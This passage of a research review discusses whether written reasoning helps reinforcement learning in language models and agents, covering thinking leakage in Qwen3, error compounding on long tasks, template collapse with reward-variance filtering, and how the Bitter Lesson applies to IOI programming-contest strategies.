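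The version without reasoning counts objects by first marking a point on each one and then counting the points. Its answer therefore already contains the intermediate steps that matter.

Yu and colleagues point to a similar result in image classification from *CLS-RL* (Ming Li and colleagues, 2025). Zhong and Lai, who are listed first on the theory-of-mind study, also worked on *CLS-RL*, so this is not a dispute between a group that favors reasoning and one that doesn't.

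### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps when an answer depends on intermediate results that the model can put into words. A model can use a written step such as "Sophie left before Frank moved the onion", but it is hard to think of a sentence that would help it place the edge of a box more exactly. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that most perception tasks call for a single direct prediction and offer little for verbal reasoning to work on.

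The theory-of-mind scores fit this reasonably well. For the 7B model, reasoning added 2.3 points on first-order questions and 8.7 on second-order ones, which take more steps. For the 3B model, the gains were 22 and 24 points, so the number of steps made little difference. Images themselves don't seem to be the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues also trained a vision model on two benchmarks that combine video with theory-of-mind questions, and with reasoning it averaged 82.2%, against 74.8% for supervised fine-tuning. But they did not run reinforcement learning without reasoning on those benchmarks, which would be needed to isolate the effect of reasoning.

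Model size could confound this comparison, because the perception models had 2 or 3 billion parameters and the others had 3 to 8 billion. Small models can benefit from reasoning, though, since the smaller model gained more from it than the larger one on OpenToM. Larger vision models might still benefit more from reasoning than those in *Perception-R1*.

The format reward is probably a minor problem. In GRPO, a point that every attempt earns raises the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged, so the format reward matters only while some attempts still break the format. In the theory-of-mind experiment, a correct answer without the reasoning tags and a wrong answer with all the tags would both have earned one point. This would have put the reasoning copy at a disadvantage early in training, yet it still outperformed the other copy. Training both copies without a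 format reward would show whether the reward affected the result.

### When non-thinking models start to think

The larger problem is that the no-reasoning copy may still reason. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied this in the non-thinking mode of three Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them, so the model starts with its reply. That reply can be almost any length and have any content, including reasoning.

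The researchers trained the models in non-thinking mode with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer, and then tested them in the same mode on 90 AIME problems. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. All three models came to resemble their own thinking mode.

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply, before and after | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
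| Reflection words per reply, before and after | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate after training (50% before) | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| Activation shift after training (0 before) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check". The think win rate uses the original model as a judge. For each token $y_t$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, the researchers took the probability that the original model gives it after a thinking prompt, $P_T$, and after a non-thinking prompt, $P_N$. They then averaged the logarithm of the ratio over the reply:

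$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_N(y_t)}$$

For instance, if "wait" had a probability of 3% after the thinking prompt and 1% after the other prompt, it would add log 3, or about 1.1, to the sum. A win rate of 94% means a reply from the trained model outscored a non-thinking reply from the original model in 94% of pairs.

The activation shift looks inside the network. The researchers fed the original model the same text after each of the two prompts and averaged its activations, the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer. The difference between the two averages is the direction $v$ from non-thinking to thinking. They then measured how far training had moved the activations, $\delta$, with the text and the non-thinking prompt held fixed, and calculated how much of that movement lay along $v$:

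$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 would mean that training had moved the model the full distance between the two modes along $v$. The 8B model moved 56% of that distance along $v$ and 58% of it at right angles to $v$, so training also changed the model in other ways.

### Does the leak explain the gain?

A model could learn new methods that merely look like its old thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened in the 8B model directly.

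They first multiplied the change that training had made to the weights, without training further. At three times the original change, accuracy reached 0.72, close to the 0.74 that the original model scores in thinking mode. About half of the replies contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed it. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking replies. In the replies that contained it, the marker came about nine tenths of the way through, as it does in thinking mode. Accuracy never passed 0.74 at any multiple, but most replies at higher multiples ran out of tokens before they finished, which weakens this as evidence of a ceiling.

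A second experiment swapped activations between models. While the trained model wrote, the original model read the same tokens. At almost every layer, the researchers picked out eight directions that separate thinking from non-thinking, and replaced the trained model's values along them with the original's. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model's accuracy was 0.189, so the swap removed 75% of the gain from training. Swapping values along eight random directions had almost no effect, and swapping them along the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22% of the gain. Swapping values from the trained model into the original transferred half of the gain. Each accuracy figure comes from only 180 replies, so these percentages are rough.

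The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that respond to the empty block. About 90% of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, hardly attend to the block. When the researchers prevented the 5% of heads that attend to it most from doing so, the original model moved 78% of the way toward its thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to an equal number of random heads. One of these high-attention heads could by itself reproduce 44% of the shift that training had caused. Training seems to have weakened the effect of the signal not to think.

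One result suggests that leakage is only part of the explanation. The researchers pushed the original model along its thinking direction until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model, but its accuracy reached only 0.29, against 0.43 for the trained model. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model more than how to sound thoughtful, even if most of the gain depends on abilities it already had.

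The likely cause is the same as in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, where long attempts became more common because they were correct more often. When Zhu and colleagues compared the 8B model's correct and wrong replies to the same question, the correct ones were slightly more likely to resemble thinking mode, so rewarding correctness also favors thinking. A single update with the real advantages moved the activations toward thinking mode by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among the replies to each question, the activations moved slightly the other way.

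A model trained without the labelled block can therefore still reason in its reply, and an outcome reward will favor this whenever it makes correct answers more common. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 have no separate thinking mode, but they too can write out steps in an unrestricted reply, which is why the chat study provides so little evidence about mathematics. A fair test has to restrict the reply itself, as Zhong and colleagues did by asking for only a phrase or a letter.

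## Does reasoning help models learn tasks of many steps?

Writing out its reasoning might help a trained model make fewer mistakes on a long task. Reasoning during reinforcement learning might also help a model learn the task faster. Better performance does not prove faster learning, and researchers have tested the effect on performance far more thoroughly than the effect on learning. The question matters most for agents, which are models that take an action, see its result and then choose the next one, often over dozens of turns.

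### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that it can never repair a mistake. Its chance of finishing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task at which the success rate drops to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

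| Accuracy per step | Steps at which the odds are even | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | about 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 99% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Reasoning that removes a few rare errors could therefore barely change scores on short questions and still determine whether a long task succeeds. Real models depart from the formula in both directions, because they sometimes notice and correct a mistake, and sometimes one mistake makes the next more likely.

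### Carrying out a long task

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, so they gave models both the plan and the facts. The model sees a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If it receives "crane" (40), "lemon" (−15) and "mount" (22) on successive turns, the correct totals are 40, 25 and 47.

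With one word per turn and no reasoning, every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model except the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result. Larger models completed more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake. The researchers report the same trends with chain-of-thought prompting and in thinking models, so reasoning does not fully prevent models from failing as tasks get longer.

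Reasoning made a much bigger difference when the model received all the words in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, neither Qwen3-32B nor much larger models such as Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters) could add up more than six.

| Model | Reasoning | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | fewer than 4 |
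| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

The first two rows are the most informative because R1 is the thinking version of V3, although R1 also had more training. By the formula, finishing six steps 80% of the time requires about 96% accuracy per step, and finishing 2,176 steps at the same rate requires about 99.99%.

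Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not strictly need a long chain of steps, because a model can add numbers in any order. The failures without reasoning may reflect what these models had learned to do in one pass. The same doubt applied to the rotation problems that He and colleagues gave to Qwen3. The addition task also leaves out the choices that make real work difficult.

The gain was smaller in a more realistic test. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that includes a shop and a forum. Averaged over three runs, the model completed 14.8% of the tasks (about nine) when the prompt asked only for actions, and 23.8% (about 15) when it asked for reasoning before each action. The researchers had not trained the model for these tasks with either prompt, so the result is about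 carrying out a long task, not learning one.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the one-word-per-turn experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as a run went on. The growing length of the input or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that were wrong at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

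When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm by itself. This problem almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. The researchers call this effect, in which a model's own errors make further errors more likely, self-conditioning. One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so they tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

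Self-conditioning requires an earlier error, so it cannot explain the first error in a run. Under the strict measure used for the table of horizons, a run fails at that first error. The effect matters in tasks where a model can still succeed after an error. Sinha and colleagues also found it on more realistic benchmarks, including ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

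Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But it isn't clear that the reasoning itself made the difference:

- Non-thinking models still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to reason. (That test is imperfect, because the inserted answers could contradict the reasoning before them.)
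- Removing earlier turns from the input reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models without any reasoning.
- The thinking models' input left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Reinforcement learning may also have helped, since it rewards a model for being right rather than for continuing a text plausibly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from this training, and some from what is no longer in the models' input.

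### From better execution to faster learning

Fewer mistakes could also make reinforcement learning easier. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each question takes 30 steps with a reward only at the end. At 90% accuracy per step, about 4% of attempts succeed, and half of the groups of 16 contain no success, so their identical rewards give GRPO no training signal. If reasoning raised the accuracy per step to 99%, about 74% of attempts would succeed, and fewer than one group in a hundred would have identical rewards, so almost every question would provide a training signal.

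Testing this requires training two copies of an agent and restricting one to output only actions, without reasoning, which few researchers have done. The clearest result in favor of reasoning comes from *VAGEN*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that sees its surroundings as images. The five tasks were solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake, navigating a 3D environment, manipulating objects with a robot, and reconstructing a picture as vector graphics.

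One copy could output only an executable action, and it averaged 0.28 across the five tasks, barely above the untrained model's 0.21. Another could write free-form reasoning before each action and averaged 0.67. A third, which had to describe the current scene and predict the next one, reached 0.76. The leakage of reasoning that Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen3's non-thinking mode is unlikely to have affected this comparison, because the first copy could not write free text.

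*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier text-only study by many of the same researchers, found much less benefit from reasoning. The study trained Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters on Sokoban and on Bandit, where the model chooses once between a safer and a riskier option. The options are named after professions, such as Teacher and Engineer, and the test used new names. A reversed version also swapped the expected link between profession and risk. The table gives success rates for copies trained with and without reasoning.

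| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit, new names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Bandit, reversed | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban, new vocabulary | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Reasoning helped on the single-decision task but not on the tasks that take many moves. Most of the Sokoban differences are tiny. On larger boards, the difference is six puzzles solved versus seven, out of 256.

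The reasoning also got shorter during training. In Sokoban, the average length fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 training steps and 90 after 200, while the copy without reasoning ended at 60. By then the two copies were not very different, so the comparison is weak evidence about what sustained reasoning could have done. In Bandit, the reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18, but it remained longer, at 31 tokens, in the reversed version, where the obvious choice is misleading.

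Hanna and Corrado would expect training to drop a thought once the agent does as well without it. That may explain why reasoning faded in Bandit, where the model reached 100%, but not why it faded in Sokoban, where the model still failed on nearly four out of five puzzles. *RAGEN* suggests that the reward came too late and carried too little detail. A model earns the same reward whether it worked out a route or found one by chance, and some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning. The paper recommends rewards that take the reasoning into account, which raises the separate question of how to grade its steps.

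It is hard to say why the two studies disagree. The *VAGEN* model was six times larger, saw images and trained on a wider range of tasks. A very small model may reason too poorly about Sokoban for its reasoning to be worth reinforcing.

Both comparisons also fail to isolate the effect of reasoning on learning. In *VAGEN*, the copy trained without reasoning was also tested without it, so the other copy's better execution at test time could explain the whole gap. A cleaner experiment would also test the copy trained with reasoning on actions alone. If that copy still did better, reasoning during training would have helped it learn something it could use without reasoning.

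### Reasoning that stops responding to the task

The length of a model's reasoning doesn't fully show whether that reasoning is fading, because the model can keep producing irrelevant text. The first *RAGEN* study found that training often improved an agent for a while before its success rate collapsed. The agent's reasoning was varied early in a run, but later it repeated a few fixed phrases. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, to detect this change.

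Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a kind of collapse that entropy does not detect. A model facing a Sokoban board might write that it should get behind the box and push it to the target, and phrase this differently every time. The wording varies, but the advice fits every board. The researchers call this template collapse, and they describe it with an identity from information theory:

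$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the input is fixed, which the usual entropy measures track. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much information the reasoning contains about the input. In template collapse, $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high while $I(X;Z)$ falls toward zero.

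Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the researchers use a matching test. For a batch of inputs, they calculate the model's probability of producing each piece of reasoning after every input. If the reasoning depends on its input, it should be most probable after that one. If it is a template, the test matches it to the right input no more often than chance, or one time in 64 for a batch of 64. A finer version measures how much more probable the reasoning is after its own input than on average across the batch. Neither version needs a second model.

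During training without any remedy, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, its best version had a moderate correlation with success of 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The measure is therefore better suited to warning of trouble than to predicting a score.

#### Why templates take over

The explanation in *RAGEN-2* starts from the two parts of a training update. One part comes from the reward and favors attempts that did better than others on the same question. The other comes from regularisation, the terms that keep the model close to its reference copy and encourage variety in its output. Regularisation acts in the same way whatever the question is. The reward's part has an upper limit that depends on how much the rewards $R$ vary between attempts at the same question $x$:

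$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

The constant $C$ reflects how sensitive the attempts' probabilities are to changes in the weights. When every attempt earns nearly the same reward, the right-hand side is close to zero, but regularisation continues at full strength. Many such updates push the model toward text that is varied and fluent but does not depend on the question. The researchers sorted questions into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward's part grew steadily with the variance, while the regularisation part stayed flat.

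(The bound uses advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would instead magnify small differences in reward, including those due to luck.)

#### Filtering by reward variance

The proposed remedy leaves out questions whose attempts all earn similar rewards. Before each update, the researchers rank the questions by reward variance and keep those with the highest variance until they account for a set share of the total, usually 90%. Suppose eight questions have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The first two account for 9 of the total of 10, so the model learns only from those two. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 questions out of eight.

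The table shows the best success rates of Qwen2.5-3B under two training methods. In MetaMathQA, the model answers math questions over several tries, and in Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | PPO | PPO, filtered | GRPO | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
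| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

The filter helped most in Sokoban, where the model had the most to learn. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because the update used fewer attempts. Small differences may not be reliable, since the researchers report 12.9% in one comparison and 15.6% in another for what appears to be the same unfiltered setup.

To test whether reward variance was the cause, the researchers trained four models on Sokoban, each using only one quarter of the questions in every update, grouped by reward variance. The models trained on the two quarters with the highest variance reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, while those trained on the two with the lowest reached 10.7% and 11.0%. This supports the view that variance makes a question useful for training.

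The evidence that templates themselves cause the poor results is weaker. In another test, the researchers kept all the questions but only the half of the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, although a measure of how well the reasoning matched its input fell from 0.83 to 0.20. So an agent can improve while its reasoning becomes more generic, and template collapse may be partly a symptom of weak rewards.

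The filter also depends on reward variance being informative. In Frozen Lake, the agent can slip in a random direction, so identical decisions may earn different rewards. When the researchers raised the randomness to 80% or more, the filter's advantage disappeared. Filtering can also do harm when all questions have similar variance, because it then discards useful data. In one such GRPO run on Frozen Lake, it lowered the success rate by five points.

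### Thinking longer or acting more

An agent can spend extra tokens on reasoning longer before an action or on taking more actions, but only new actions bring in new information. For example, an agent that thinks longer about one hotel will not learn that there is a better one on the next page.

Shen and colleagues compared these uses of tokens in their WebArena experiment. In one version, they told the agent to wait and think again before each action. In another, they sampled several possible actions at every step and took the most common one. Neither raised success by more than three percentage points. In a third, whenever the agent announced that it had finished, they told it to pause, think again and continue if necessary. This raised success from about 23% to at least 28%. Because this instruction also asks for more reasoning, the gain comes from reconsidering and acting together. Too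 many reminders confused the agent and led it to change correct answers.

The researchers then trained the agent to imitate its own successful attempts. They varied the maximum number of steps per attempt and tested the resulting agents on the full WebArena benchmark and on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites.

| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
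| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a high step limit from the start made the WebVoyager agent worse than no training, because it drifted into aimless exploration. In an earlier run with a limit of 20 steps, the agent had learned to associate going back or clicking random links with success, since those actions appeared in attempts that succeeded by chance. Starting with short attempts let the agent learn the basic skills first. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also lengthens the interaction in stages and reports that this makes agents less prone to collapse.

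As the agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* learned to take more steps, it wrote less reasoning at each one. Its success rate rose at the same time, so shorter reasoning does not always mean that an agent is getting worse. Some of the lost reasoning might have been useful, though. Asked for a GitHub project from 2022, the agent noted that the one it had found dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway. The researchers suggest that more deliberate reasoning at each step could prevent such mistakes. They did not train a version without reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

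### One reward for a long episode

Longer episodes make learning harder, whether the extra tokens go to reasoning or to actions. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord describes this problem in terms of information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is more predictable, about 0.47 bits on average if the model succeeds 10% of the time. The model may have to write thousands or millions of tokens to obtain that one reward.

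| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining (Ord's estimate) | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, long agent task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord guessed a million tokens for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If that guess is right, a token of reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information as a token of pretraining.

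Reasoning can make the reward less predictable and therefore more informative, although it also makes every episode longer, which seems to count against it by this argument. For example, an action in the 30-step task might take 10 tokens by itself and 200 with reasoning. If reasoning raises the success rate from 4% to 74%, the information in each reward rises from about 0.25 to 0.83 bits, while the episode grows from 300 tokens to 6,000. The model then learns about three times as much from each attempt, but about a sixth as much from each token. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time and compute it takes to generate tokens compared with running an attempt, which can be slow when it involves a slow website or a robot.

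Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. He adds that a bit about success at the task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a random web page. Developers can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use much of the extra information. To explain why reinforcement learning has still succeeded, he guesses that it teaches narrow skills in depth but does less for general ability.

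When a long episode earns a single reward, it is also unclear which part of the episode earned it. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, where the agent is made of two models. An actor chooses the moves, and every six steps a thinker reviews the history, guesses at hidden rules of the environment and proposes a new plan. When the researchers gave every thought in an episode the same final reward, training became unstable or collapsed.

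They solved this by training on one thought at a time. The thinker wrote several thoughts from the same point in a task, and a fixed actor continued from each one for a limited number of steps. A thought received a reward of 1 if the actor then made progress and 0 if it did not. Because the actor and the history were the same each time, differences in reward were much easier to trace to the thought.

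The resulting 7-billion-parameter thinker raised the average scores of two untrained actors by about 14 and 19 points across five text-based environments. With Llama 3 8B as the actor, the score on ALFWorld rose from 32.2 to 63.5. The actors already wrote short thoughts before each move, so the experiment compares brief reasoning alone with brief reasoning plus occasional deep reviews. The gain also includes the effects of the thinker's supervised training on about 10,800 examples and the extra computation it uses. Still, the experiment suggests reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in long tasks when training assigns the reward to the thought that led to it.

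### Longer tasks in practice

The tasks that models can complete have grown much longer while reasoning models have spread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sinha and colleagues and Ord both cite METR's earlier finding that this horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

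If the compounding formula held, each doubling would require the error rate per step to fall by about half. Better reasoning could have contributed to that, but developers also used larger models, more training data and better tools over the same period. METR's measurements do not separate these causes.

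## What does the Bitter Lesson say about how a model should think?

Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so developers can train larger models for longer. Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based his essay *The Bitter Lesson* on this trend. He argued that AI researchers keep trying to program their own understanding into machines, and that simpler methods with more computation keep outperforming those attempts. The essay does not discuss language models, but other researchers have since used its argument against designing a model's reasoning by hand.

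### Seventy years of examples

Sutton draws on four fields.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding, so that programs could search less | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
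| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks with very little built in |

He finds the same pattern in all of them:

1. Researchers keep putting what they know about a field into their systems.
2. Results improve at first, and the researchers enjoy seeing their ideas work.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
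4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers treat their computing budget as fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the method that was best for the old budget no longer is.

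This explains why built-in knowledge becomes unnecessary. Sutton gives three reasons why it would also do harm: time spent adding it is time not spent on general methods, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and the added knowledge makes a system more complicated and harder to scale.

Sutton advises building in only methods that can discover things, chiefly search and learning. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", without our discoveries already inside them. He warns against building in "how we think we think", which applies directly to reasoning because people may be wrong about how their own thinking works.

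The vision example is less one-sided than the others. Sutton notes that modern networks still use certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. People designed both, so the more successful method contains some human knowledge.

### From chess programs to chains of thought

Applied to a model's reasoning, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The computing power available to train and run models will keep growing.
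2. A designed way of reasoning contains its developers' ideas about thinking, which do not improve as computing power grows.
3. Reinforcement learning on results can discover ways of reasoning, and it discovers better ones as computing power grows.
4. With enough computing power, learned reasoning will therefore outperform designed reasoning.
5. A design also gets in the way of learning, because it takes up developers' effort and discourages the model from trying anything else.
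6. Developers should therefore reward results and leave the reasoning free.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that designs do lasting harm. If they didn't, developers could use a design for as long as it helped and then drop it.

The claim about reinforcement learning also needs a qualification. More computation allows more attempts at a question, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them unless some succeed.

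Hyung Won Chung, who worked on the reasoning model o1 at OpenAI, summarized the position in the title of a talk, "Don't teach. Incentivize". In *Stanford CS25* (2024), Chung also examined the extra structures in an older transformer design in terms of scaling. DeepSeek's researchers drew much the same lesson from their work on R1, in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone. They wrote that instead of explicitly teaching the model, "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

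### A test at the programming olympiad

The best-known comparison between a hand-built strategy and a learned one is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky et al., 2025). It describes three OpenAI models that write a long chain of thought before answering. o1 is a general reasoning model. o1-ioi is o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems, which OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). o3 is o1's successor.

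The IOI is a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems worth 100 points each, with up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem consists of subtasks with different constraints, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some of the points. A contestant's score on each subtask is their best over all submissions.

For o1-ioi, OpenAI's researchers designed a procedure around the model. They split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate version of the problem statement for each. The model wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask. The hard part was choosing the 50 programs most likely to score.

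To compare the programs, the researchers had the model write generators that produce random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. They kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until they had 256 for each subtask. They then ran all the programs on these inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. Correct programs usually give the same outputs, but a program can be wrong in many different ways.

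The system then ranked the clusters. It scored each program on a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs and whether it failed the public test cases. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The researchers set the weights by simulating earlier olympiads. The system submitted programs from the best clusters, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest and dropping each subtask once it had full marks.

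o3 needed much less of this. It received the whole problem in a single prompt and made 1,024 attempts at it. The researchers submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computation.

| Model | How programs were chosen | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
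| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

The hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's score by 57 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of the contest. The score with 10,000 submissions shows that the model had written much better programs than the ones the strategy selected. o3 passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points with only 50 submissions.

El-Kishky and colleagues also report that when a problem was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was simple and slow but easy to get right, and compared its outputs with those of the fast program intended for submission. This resembles part of what the researchers had built by hand for o1-ioi, but they say it emerged in o3 from reinforcement learning.

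The results on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the competitors, follow the same pattern. o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 by itself and 2214 with the full hand-built strategy, while o3 reached 2724. The simplest part of the strategy, discarding programs that failed the public tests, raised o1-ioi's rating to 2092, accounting for 285 of the 407 points gained.

### What the comparison leaves open

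Both contests fit Sutton's pattern, because human design helped at first and then a model with more training did better without it. But o3 differed from o1-ioi in several ways. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, and the version that took the olympiad problems also had newer training data. That data ended before the olympiad took place, and a search found none of the olympiad's problems in it. A fair comparison would test o3 both with and without the hand-built strategy. If the strategy raised o3's score well above 395.64, human design would still be useful, even though o3 could win a gold medal without it.

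People also chose o3's selection rule, which was to submit the attempts that used the most computation. The rule is simple, but it relies on a human guess that more computation means a better program.

The o1-ioi strategy doesn't clearly fall on either side of Sutton's argument. He names search as one of the two methods that scale with computation, and writing 10,000 programs and testing them is a search. The researchers mainly designed how to carry it out. Sutton advises that "the search for [good approximations] should be by our methods, not by us", which still allows people to design the search methods. His objection applies more strongly to a design that contains a particular solution or a fixed idea of how to find one.

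The strategy also chose among finished programs and did not prescribe how the model reasoned about each one, so the result offers little evidence about prescribing forms of reasoning during training.

### Hand-built search with open models

Hand-built search remained useful after o3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes GenCluster, a similar system developed at NVIDIA. The team tested it on the 2025 olympiad using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

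GenCluster generates 5,000 programs for each subtask and clusters them by their outputs on 100 test inputs. It then ranks the clusters in a tournament, with each cluster represented by its program with the longest reasoning. The model compares two representatives at a time and picks the one it judges better. Each cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents, and GenCluster submits programs from the clusters with the most wins first.

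| How GenCluster's researchers chose 50 submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the majority | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| Full GenCluster | 446.75 |

The full system reached the gold medal range. Choosing the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, scored worse than choosing at random, so a simple rule that works for one model can fail for another. Within a cluster, however, choosing the longest reasoning as the representative scored 40 points more than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues warn that long reasoning can also be a sign of confusion.

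A defender of the Bitter Lesson could reply that a better-trained model would not need the tournament. OpenAI reported 533.29 points at the same olympiad but did not publish its method or how much computation it used, so the score is not evidence for either side.

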